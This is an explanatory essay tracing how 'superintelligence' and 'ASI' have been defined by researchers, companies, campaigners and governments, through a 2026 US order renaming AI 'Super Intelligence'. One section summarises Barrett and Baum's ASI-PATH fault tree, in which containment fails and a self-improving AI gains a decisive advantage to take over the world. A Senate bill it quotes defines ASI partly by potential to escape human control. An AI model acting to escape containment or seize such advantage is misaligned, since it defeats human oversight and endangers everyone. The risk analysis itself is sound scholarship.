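CYD Campus is a Swiss government cyber-defence research centre. Its report and the two texts from 2025 and 2026 by other writers all omit Bostrom's requirement of a wide margin, so a machine only slightly better than people at everything would qualify. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also states that most experts still regard current AI as ANI, which it defines as a system with "a single narrow function", although general-purpose chatbots fit that description badly.

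Company explainers added more colourful language. According to Nerlich, the June 2024 Economic Times item followed Bostrom's definition with a passage, apparently taken from an IBM blog, that described an ASI as an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being". Urban had used openly religious language in 2015, writing that an ASI would amount to "an omnipotent God on Earth".

### What the frequency counts measure

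Nerlich looked at four sources of data on "superintelligence". The first, the OED's frequency chart, shows only a gradual rise from 1920 and stops in 2010. In Google's Ngram Viewer, the word's share of all words in scanned books stays near zero until around 2014 and then climbs steeply. This is good evidence that authors used the word more often, but it doesn't distinguish discussion of the idea from mentions of Bostrom's book, because a case-insensitive search also counts every citation of his title.

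Google Trends measures searches, not writing. Searches for "superintelligence" peaked in 2020, when the film *Superintelligence* came out. The tool scales all its figures against the highest one, so a burst of interest in the film makes every other year look quieter. Nerlich noticed that almost all the related searches listed under the graph were about Bostrom's book, so some people were looking for the book, though the graph doesn't show how many.

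Her last source was the news database Nexis, where coverage first rises around 2014 and then almost vertically around 2022. She thinks ChatGPT probably caused the second rise, but it came out on 30 November 2022, so it cannot explain any increase earlier that year. Nexis can count the same agency story many times if several newspapers print it, and its totals also grow when it adds newspapers, but neither effect is likely to produce a near-vertical rise on its own.

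None of these counts measures "ASI", so a reader who learned that term from Urban's article would not appear in them. Yearly figures also cannot separate the article's effect from that of Bostrom's book, which came out about six months earlier.

More recent counts cover related terms. Estrada (2025), in *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade*, reported that the data firm FactSet had searched transcripts of calls with investors held between 15 September and 4 December 2025 and found that 306 S&P 500 companies had mentioned "AI". The count shows that large companies routinely discussed AI, but it doesn't distinguish mentions of customer-service chatbots from predictions of superintelligence.

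Companies may also have a reason to mention AI. FactSet (2026) found that shares in companies that mentioned AI on their first-quarter calls had risen by an average of 13.1 per cent since the end of 2025, against 7.7 per cent for the others. The median rise was slightly lower for the companies that mentioned AI, at 5.5 per cent against 6.2 per cent, so a few very large gains probably explain the higher average.

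WSB-TV's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) reports a more relevant count by the investment site the Motley Fool, which found 29 companies that had used AGI language in filings with the US financial regulator since 2023. Lawyers check such filings closely, so a mention there is more deliberate than a remark on a call, though it may only warn investors about a possible risk. Anyone who repeats the search would also need to exclude "adjusted gross income", which has the same initials. The headline's phrase "smarter-than-human AI" describes ASI better than it describes AGI.

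No similar count of "superintelligence" or "ASI" is known for 2025 or 2026. Such a count would have to exclude the names of companies and laboratories, such as Safe Superintelligence and Meta Superintelligence Labs. From late September 2026, it would also have to account for American federal documents that use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.

### ASI in the dictionaries

On 3 March 2025 Cambridge Dictionary included "artificial superintelligence" in a blog post about new words, along with "agentic AI" (AI that acts without a person's input) and "XAI" (explainable AI). The post does not show whether the editors have added "artificial superintelligence" to the dictionary itself.

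The post gives "XAI" its own entry, but "ASI" appears only in the TechTarget passage quoted as an example under "artificial superintelligence". The editors may have thought the full phrase more useful to learners, since "ASI" has so many other meanings. Although the phrase was new to the list, Jack Schwartz had already written about "artificial superintelligences" in 1987.

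## How researchers have defined and graded ASI

Shane Legg's 2008 thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", used a measure of intelligence that makes no reference to people. Later researchers defined ASI by comparing it with people, some with the best individuals and others with tens of thousands of experts working together. A system can therefore qualify as an ASI under one definition and fall well short under another.

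### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg developed the measure with another AI researcher, Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person or a program. An environment is anything that responds to those choices, such as a game of chess, and it gives the agent rewards for doing well. Their formula is:

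Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score, now known as the Legg-Hutter score.
- μ is one environment. The sign Σ means that the terms for all environments are added together. The full set contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
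- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Two environments illustrate how the weights work. In the first, a button game from the paper, the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. The second is chess. If the shortest programs for them were 3 and 10 bits long (real programs would be much longer), the weights would be 1/8 and 1/1024, so the button game would count 128 times as much as chess.

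| Agent | Button game | Chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 | 0 × 1/1024 = 0 | 0.1125 |
| Chess specialist | 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125 | 1 × 1/1024 ≈ 0.0010 | 0.0135 |

The learner scores about eight times as much as the specialist, although the specialist plays perfect chess. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

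There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They argued that IQ tests already rely on it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

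The economists Dominitz and Manski reject this step in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They consider "simplicity" too vague, and know of no serious reason to think that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. The second objection is harder to answer than the first, because program length is an exact measure once someone has chosen a programming language. Only a limited number of environments have descriptions below any given length, so the weights must eventually become tiny for complex environments if their total is to be finite, but they don't have to halve with each additional bit.

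Legg and Hutter also described AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, under the heading "A super intelligent agent". AIXI considers every environment it might be in, treats simple ones as more likely, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that, for the same reason, the definition is not straightforward to turn into a practical test.

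In this early usage, "super intelligent" described the theoretical maximum. The formula does not mark a human level, and Legg and Hutter did not know what a person would score. They suggested that the score might not be very high compared with those of some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

### ASI in scholarly titles and models

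In June 2015, eleven months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published *Artificial Superintelligence*. The publisher's page describes the book as a foundational text for "the new science of AI safety engineering". The title phrase means a superintelligent machine, but Yampolskiy did not use it consistently. His first chapter is about "Superintelligent Machines" and his last is about "Future Superintelligence". He is not known to have explained the title. The word "artificial" suits a book about machines and also distinguished the title from Bostrom's.

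*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, April 2016) uses "ASI" throughout and defines an ASI as an AI "significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects". Seth Baum did not use "ASI" when he reviewed Barrat's book in October 2013, so he probably adopted it in the next two and a half years. He and Anthony Barrett credit no one with the term. Their reference list omits Barrat's and Yampolskiy's books but includes *Singularity Hypotheses*, which has "Artificial Superintelligence" in two headings. Yampolskiy also commented on a draft, so they could have picked up the phrase from him.

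Barrett and Baum do not explain why they chose the term, but the abbreviation gave them a name for their model, ASI-PATH, and short compounds such as "ASI safety". They also needed the word "artificial" to distinguish AI from enhanced people, who might be superintelligent too. One of their proposals for reducing the risk was to enhance people, for example by uploading their minds, so that they could keep up with AI.

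ASI-PATH is partly a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The catastrophe is at the top, and below it are six conditions that must all hold:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Someone builds an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
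- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

In this model, an ASI is dangerous because it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. The definition is stricter than the model requires, because a machine that wrote bad poetry could have such a lead without being better than humans "in all respects".

Barrett and Baum also spelled out "artificial superintelligence" in the title of a second paper, on managing the risks of ASI research, which is cited in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). Other researchers set a much lower standard for ASI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses the popular series ANI, AGI and ASI, and defines ASI only as "more capable than a human".

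### Google DeepMind's levels

In November 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which puts ASI at the top of a detailed scale. The scale grades systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do that well.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General system |
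|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI, such as ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
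| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | ASI |

Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso". Their percentiles are relative only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach the stated level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

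The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is larger than it looks from the percentiles. If a million people have a skill, a Level 4 system at the 99th percentile may still be worse than ten thousand of them, while a Level 5 system is better than all of them. But unlike Bostrom's definition, Level 5 does not require a wide margin, so a system that narrowly beat the best person at each task would qualify as an ASI.

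Cambridge Dictionary's definition requires an ASI to act on its own, but this scale does not. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. They note that people may choose to give a capable system little autonomy.

The levels do not specify which tasks count or how many of them a system must master. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead graded generality on five levels. This would help classify a system that is superhuman at half of all intellectual tasks, which is neither narrow nor fully general. *Definitional alignment before capability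 alignment* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's scale has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests.

A rival scale does require a margin. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves its top level, "Superintelligence", for a system that beats teams of experts in every family of tasks tested. The system must also keep improving itself and score near the maximum for coordination and for embodiment (acting in the physical world). The paper suggests a margin of two standard errors over the experts. A standard error measures how uncertain an average is, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With enough tasks, a system barely ahead of the experts could therefore pass this part of the test. For example, if a system's lead had a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, the system would need an average lead of 4 points on 25 tasks but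 only 0.2 points on 10,000.

In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team, which included Morris and Legg, proposed a way to compare AI systems with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The team would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of those adults each system outperforms.

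This method works better for AGI than for ASI. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that it is hard to estimate the uncertainty around a maximum. A sample is also unlikely to include the best people in the world. If the sample had 1,000 people, about one person in a thousand outside it would be expected to beat its top performer, so a system that outperformed everyone in the sample could still be worse than about a million people in every billion.

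### Twenty thousand experts for ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, compares an ASI with large organisations rather than individuals. It expands the abbreviation as "artificial general superintelligence", although the initials would be AGSI. The word "general" makes it clear that an ASI must be superhuman at virtually everything people do, which excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

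They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person. An ASI must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years over that decade. Hiring 200,000 experts for a single year would probably not be enough to match their result, because some steps in a project cannot start until others finish.

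Bostrom dropped the comparison with groups in 1997, and Genewein and colleagues bring it back for a practical reason. One ASI might consist of millions of copies of a program running at the same time, which would make it hard to decide whether to compare it with one person or many. Requiring the system to outperform the largest useful group of people avoids that decision.

The imaginary experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without this limit, the standard would rise whenever people got better tools. The experts could even spend nine years building an ASI and then have it solve the problem in the tenth, so the AI being tested might never beat them. Genewein and colleagues assume that experts with 2010 technology could not build an ASI in the time allowed.

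Holding the technology fixed keeps the standard stable, but it also makes the contest impossible to run, since no one can assemble 20,000 experts who know nothing discovered after 2010. The numbers are best read as an illustration of scale. The paper's summary gives looser figures, with "thousands" of experts working for "years".

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI by "human obsolescence". A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. This could be a much higher standard, because people might still contribute to a system that already outperformed every organisation. The researchers rejected this definition partly because it could mislead readers into thinking that people would no longer matter, when an ASI would still need people to direct it towards results they found worthwhile.

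The paper's scale ends at "universal AI", which is another name for AIXI. Legg and Hutter, who called AIXI "super intelligent" in 2007, co-wrote the paper with others and now use ASI for something well below that theoretical limit.

### One system under each definition

A hypothetical system is slightly better than the best specialist at almost every kind of intellectual work, from contract law to drug design, but worse than a good comedian at telling jokes. In one year, its copies can together achieve more than 500 experts would in ten. It has no robot body and cannot improve its own design.

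| Definition | Is it an ASI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score, 2007 | No answer | The score has no threshold |
| Bostrom, 1997 | No | It is not "much smarter" than the best human brains |
| Barrett and Baum, 2016 | No | Its lead is small, and it is worse at jokes |
| *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2022 | Yes | It is more capable than a human |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | It outperforms everyone at most tasks |
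| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, 2025 | No | It has no body and does not improve itself |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | No | It can outdo 500 experts but not tens of thousands |

If the system's makers increased its lead until no specialist came close to it except at telling jokes, it would meet Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions, but still fail Barrett and Baum's. Whether it met Genewein and colleagues' definition would depend on how well its copies worked together. The definitions mostly agree that an ASI must be good at nearly everything. They disagree more about whom it must outperform and by how much.

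### Interchangeable terms and missing thresholds

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. They propose keeping roughly the usual meanings of the first two terms and reserving "ultraintelligence" for a system that surpasses all human intelligence and can improve its own architecture.

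The complaint is fair, but El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's solution adds to the confusion. I. J. Good treated self-improvement as a consequence of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, not as part of it. They also write that Bostrom replaced "ultraintelligence" with "superintelligence", which treats the two words as synonyms. They attribute a definition to Bostrom's 2014 book that includes the three examples from his 1997 paper.

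Better evidence for the complaint is that researchers classify the same thing differently. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane count generative AI as narrow AI, whereas Morris and colleagues had called ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI" two years earlier. Morris and colleagues also placed existing definitions of AGI on different levels of their scale. Several fitted Level 2, but OpenAI's, which is about replacing human labour, fitted Level 4, one step below ASI.

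Dominitz and Manski define "superintelligent" in terms of missing data, such as the incomes of people who do not answer a survey. They call a machine "superhuman" if it deals with the problems of missing data better than people do, and "superintelligent" if it somehow solves them. Nobody can observe how a patient would have responded to a treatment they did not receive, so some of these problems may have no solution, and a machine could meet every other definition of ASI without meeting this one.

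Genewein and colleagues deliberately set no sharp thresholds. Intelligence is continuous on the Legg-Hutter score, and they think a large gap between AGI and ASI matters more than the exact position of either. This suits their purpose of discussing how AI might get from one to the other, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide whether a ban on ASI covers a particular system. The official could not settle this by choosing a threshold on the Legg-Hutter score, because nobody can compute the score exactly. A practical test would have to use a limited set of tasks and, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, a real system may be far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others.

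## How companies, campaigners and governments took up the words

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all made superintelligence a stated goal between 2023 and 2025, and campaigners called for a ban on building it. Few of the companies defined the word precisely, and most avoided the abbreviation ASI. In September 2026 the United States government gave "Super Intelligence", or SI, a much wider meaning by making it the official name for all AI.

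### OpenAI in 2023

On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's leaders, published a post called "Governance of superintelligence". They described superintelligence as future AI far more capable than even AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that they did not define the term further.

Their description depends on what OpenAI meant by AGI, which its 2018 charter had defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A superintelligence would therefore have to be far better than a system that already did most jobs better than people. This standard is demanding but as vague about the margin as Bostrom's "much smarter".

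The three also wrote that within ten years AI might exceed experts' skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They did not make clear whether such a system would be a superintelligence or only an AGI.

They used "superintelligence" to separate the future systems they thought governments should inspect from the products OpenAI was already selling. They proposed an international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee the most powerful projects, and they wanted companies to remain free to develop weaker models without that kind of regulation. The Decoder reported their view that stopping superintelligence would be almost impossible and would take something like a "global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway.

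The press soon blurred the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023), published two days after the post, treated "superintelligence" as another name for AGI. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's real goal was "an artificial superintelligence", adding the word "artificial", which Altman and his colleagues had left out.

Brockman used the term at a conference in San Francisco the same month. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023) quotes him as saying that it was time to think about "not just general intelligence, but what we call super intelligence". He apparently did not expect everyone in the audience to know the term, and "what we call" could have given them the impression that OpenAI had invented it.

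In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI said it had chosen superintelligence over AGI as the target to prepare for a much higher level of capability. Existing training methods relied on people to judge a model's answers, which they would not be able to do for a system much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve this problem but disbanded it in May 2024, when both leaders left.

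### Superintelligence as a company goal

A month later Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that superintelligence was "within reach" and that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. They used the initials SSI for both the product and the company. They did not define superintelligence, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement when the product would be finished.

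In an essay of 23 September 2024, which Nerlich quotes, Altman wrote that people might have "superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", though he allowed that it might take longer. Two thousand days from then would end in March 2030, and five thousand in June 2038. He did not define superintelligence, so even in 2038 people who understood the word differently could disagree about whether he had been right.

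In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he did not explain what that sense was. By June he was calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company".

In a letter of 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta would build "personal superintelligence", which would help each user to pursue their own goals, make things and be a better friend. He contrasted this with what he described as other companies' plans to automate all valuable work centrally. He did not define superintelligence in the letter, but on a call with investors that day he defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

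Taken literally, Zuckerberg's definition allows no exceptions, unlike Bostrom's, but it doesn't require a system to surpass humans by a wide margin. It also requires far more than the letter's examples need, since an assistant could help someone be a better friend without being better at physics than anyone alive.

Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, called the aim "humanist superintelligence", or HSI, meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits. He expected it to concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. Bostrom had called such systems "domain-specific" and distinguished them from general superintelligence. A program that diagnosed illness better than any doctor but could do nothing else might therefore count as a success for Microsoft without meeting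 Bostrom's definition.

### Which companies write ASI

None of these four companies adopted "ASI" as the name of its goal. Three of them used "safe", "personal" or "humanist" where James Barrat and Tim Urban had written "artificial". These adjectives describe what is supposed to be good about the product, while "artificial" means only that it is a machine, which customers and investors already know.

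Some Asian companies did use the abbreviation. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that ASI would be ten thousand times as intelligent as people and could arrive within ten years. His figure is as hard to interpret as Barrat's claim of a thousandfold lead. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, called ASI the ultimate goal and AGI a stage on the way, the same order Urban had described.

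Ben Goertzel, who had popularised "AGI", also helped make ASI a brand name. In March 2024 his company SingularityNET and two other cryptocurrency projects announced the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and a plan to merge their tokens into one called ASI.

In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the term "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he thought had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. This is close to what others call superintelligence, so a search for that word would miss his essay, one of the better-known descriptions of the idea.

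### The campaigners' definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that if anyone built an artificial superintelligence with methods like current ones, everyone on Earth would die. The American publisher used "Superhuman AI" in the subtitle, while the British publisher used "Superintelligent AI".

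Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen result. They define a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every problem of either kind that leaves much room for improvement. Any careful adult can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, for example, so a machine can be superintelligent without being much better than people at that game.

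The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its introduction described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

"All humans" can mean each person separately or everyone together. If it means each person, the standard is almost the same as Bostrom's in 1997. If it means everyone together, a system would have to outdo humanity as a whole, a higher standard than even Google DeepMind's, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts. The statement's organisers probably meant each person, because a ban that applied only at the higher standard would permit most of what they feared.

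Both definitions include a margin and a range, which makes them more precise than anything in the announcements from OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence or Microsoft. The campaigners needed precision more than the companies did, since people can hardly support a ban without knowing what it would cover. A company may prefer a loose definition because it makes it harder for critics to show that its product falls short. Or Altman and Sutskever may simply have expected their readers to know the word.

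The critics could cite the companies' own announcements as evidence. The statement's introduction described building superintelligence as a goal of leading AI companies. In 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its rivals of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Coxon applied the word to Anthropic's work even though the company's chief executive had avoided it two years earlier.

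### A definition in a Senate bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Their bill would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. It uses the full phrase "artificial superintelligence" and sets three conditions:

- The AI can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives.
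- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "most domains or tasks".
- It has the potential to change its own functions in ways that might let it escape human control.

AI that someone could easily modify to meet all three conditions would count as well.

The word "match" makes this definition very different from the others. A system that only equalled people at most tasks would satisfy the second condition, although most writers would call it an AGI. But a system far more intelligent than any person might not be an ASI under the bill if it only answered questions and nobody could easily turn it into an autonomous agent.

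Hawley and Blumenthal in effect defined a dangerous kind of machine rather than a level of intelligence. That is reasonable in a bill about risk, since an autonomous system that rewrites itself could do serious harm before it was much more intelligent than people. But using their definition to predict when superintelligence will arrive would give a much earlier date than using Bostrom's.

| Text | Name | Requirement |
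|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Superintelligence | Far more capable than AGI |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Safe superintelligence, SSI | None given |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Personal superintelligence | Surpasses human intelligence in every way |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Much better than any human at almost all prediction and steering |
| Senate bill, 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | At least matches people at most tasks, works autonomously and might alter itself |
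| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Humanist superintelligence, HSI | Very advanced, serves people and stays within limits |

### How SI became the American government's name for AI

In June 2026 Donald Trump's administration was still using the ordinary term, "artificial intelligence". The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued that month, has the term in its title and uses "AI" throughout its opening. Trump began to campaign for a new name in September, amid protests over data centres and fears about jobs.

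Trump chose "super" himself. He told the United Nations that "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake", as Walker reported. He had already asked followers on his social network, Truth Social, to vote on names, and in at least one poll they preferred "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a poll with the opposite result, in which "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc places that vote after the speech, in which case it only confirmed a choice Trump had already announced.

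Walker noted that "superintelligence" already had a meaning and could not establish whether Trump meant to refer to it. "SI" had stood for superintelligence on the Extropians mailing list in 1996, but no known evidence connects that use with Trump's.

On the mailing list, "super" replaced "synthetic", and in Trump's proposal it replaced "artificial". Both of the words it replaced describe a mind's origin. List members also changed what they meant by SI, but Trump's proposal changed only the name.

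The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order signed on 29 September, justifies the term "Super Intelligence" by citing the abilities of the newest systems. In a passage that Giella quotes, it describes them as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". This argument applies at best to frontier models, but the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which also covers simpler systems such as spam filters.

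Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis from the following day, sets out what the order changed. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows. They do not have to rewrite old regulations and contracts, and Congress's statutes still refer to AI. A company that deals with the government may therefore find "SI" in an agency's guidance and "AI" in the law behind it, and have to work out whether the two terms cover the same systems.

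Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sixty days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence to put before Congress. In an article of 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the one in the order. A new definition could equally narrow the term to highly capable systems or write the broad meaning into law.

Technology executives gave their support on the day of the signing. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted a page with his own signature and those of six industry leaders, including Zuckerberg, Brockman and Amodei. In *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) mentions a separate "SI accord". The executives may have signed that instead of the order, which needs only the president's signature.

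Their signatures do not show that their companies changed how they use the word. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". His warning would make no sense under the order's definition, by which Meta had already been selling Super Intelligence for years.

### How people have used SI since the order

Trump said people who still used the term "artificial intelligence" were "the enemy", but his departments have used it alongside "Super Intelligence". Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a supply-chain agreement, describes it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and six of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

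Some officials have enforced the new term in speech. On 13 November, while a telecommunications fault grounded flights across the country, a reporter at the White House asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," according to Hendrix, who thought he almost seemed to be joking. The exchange nevertheless shows that the reporter was still saying "AI" as a matter of course six weeks after the order.

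Giella reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 30 September to keep writing "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government called it.

In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The scope of such a ban would depend on the definition. In the older sense, it would cover machines far more intelligent than people, but a statute that used the order's sense would ban every spam filter and route planner.

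Trump seems to take the word as a claim about ability. On 4 December he said the technology was "not artificial, it's super", and added, "Sometimes it might be too super."

### The dialogue with China

The United States and China first agreed to talk about "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to the dialogue during Trump's visit to China. The word "super" appeared only after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, three days after Trump's speech at the United Nations.

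Late on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents". SI here means AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI by the new name.

The Chinese government's announcement does not support this. The State Council, China's cabinet, published an English text on 26 September that is nearly identical to the American one, but uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), a report published the same day by the state news agency Xinhua, also uses "artificial intelligence (AI)" and mentions no agreement about names. Xi may have accepted the American term in conversation, but China did not use it when describing the agreement publicly.

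Translation would also have been an obstacle, because Chinese has separate terms for artificial intelligence (*réngōng zhìnéng*) and superintelligence (*chāojí zhìnéng*). A literal translation of the American name would have referred to talks about superintelligence alone.

News organisations treated the two governments' wording differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) used the American name in its headline and reported the agreement on terminology as fact. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) kept "AI" for China's position and attributed "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to the United States, which is the safer reading of the documents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* printed both governments' texts but wrongly said that Trump had coined "super intelligence". The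 word is about two centuries old, and it has been applied to machines for decades.

The name also affects what the agreement seems to cover. Stan noted that the White House did not define an "SI incident". In the official sense, the channel might carry news of any serious failure or attack involving AI, which fits an earlier American proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. In the older sense, the channel would be for news about machines far beyond the human level. Kratsios wrote that the United States supported "dialogue on super intelligence" but would not let it "drift toward global governance". His warning covers very different things depending on which sense a reader has in mind.

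In November a Voice of America headline referred to American and Chinese agreement on human control of "military SI". The American government funds the broadcaster, so "SI" there almost certainly has the official meaning, which would include the software a drone uses to recognise a vehicle. A reader who knew only Bostrom's sense could conclude that both armies had a superintelligence or expected to have one soon.

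### Whether the word is religious or promotional

Nerlich ended her 2024 history of the word by suggesting that it was going back "from the digital to the divine". She thought superintelligence might be "something you believe in" rather than something people could recognise. She added that projecting agency onto something beyond humans was perhaps more dangerous than the machine itself.

Her criticism fits some uses better than others. Altman predicted superintelligence without giving any means of recognising it, so his readers could take the prediction on faith but could not test it. Bostrom and the Google DeepMind researchers at least described what a machine would have to do, which people can check by comparing its work with an expert's. Nerlich's most religious modern example, the company blog's "super-being", goes well beyond Bostrom's definition.

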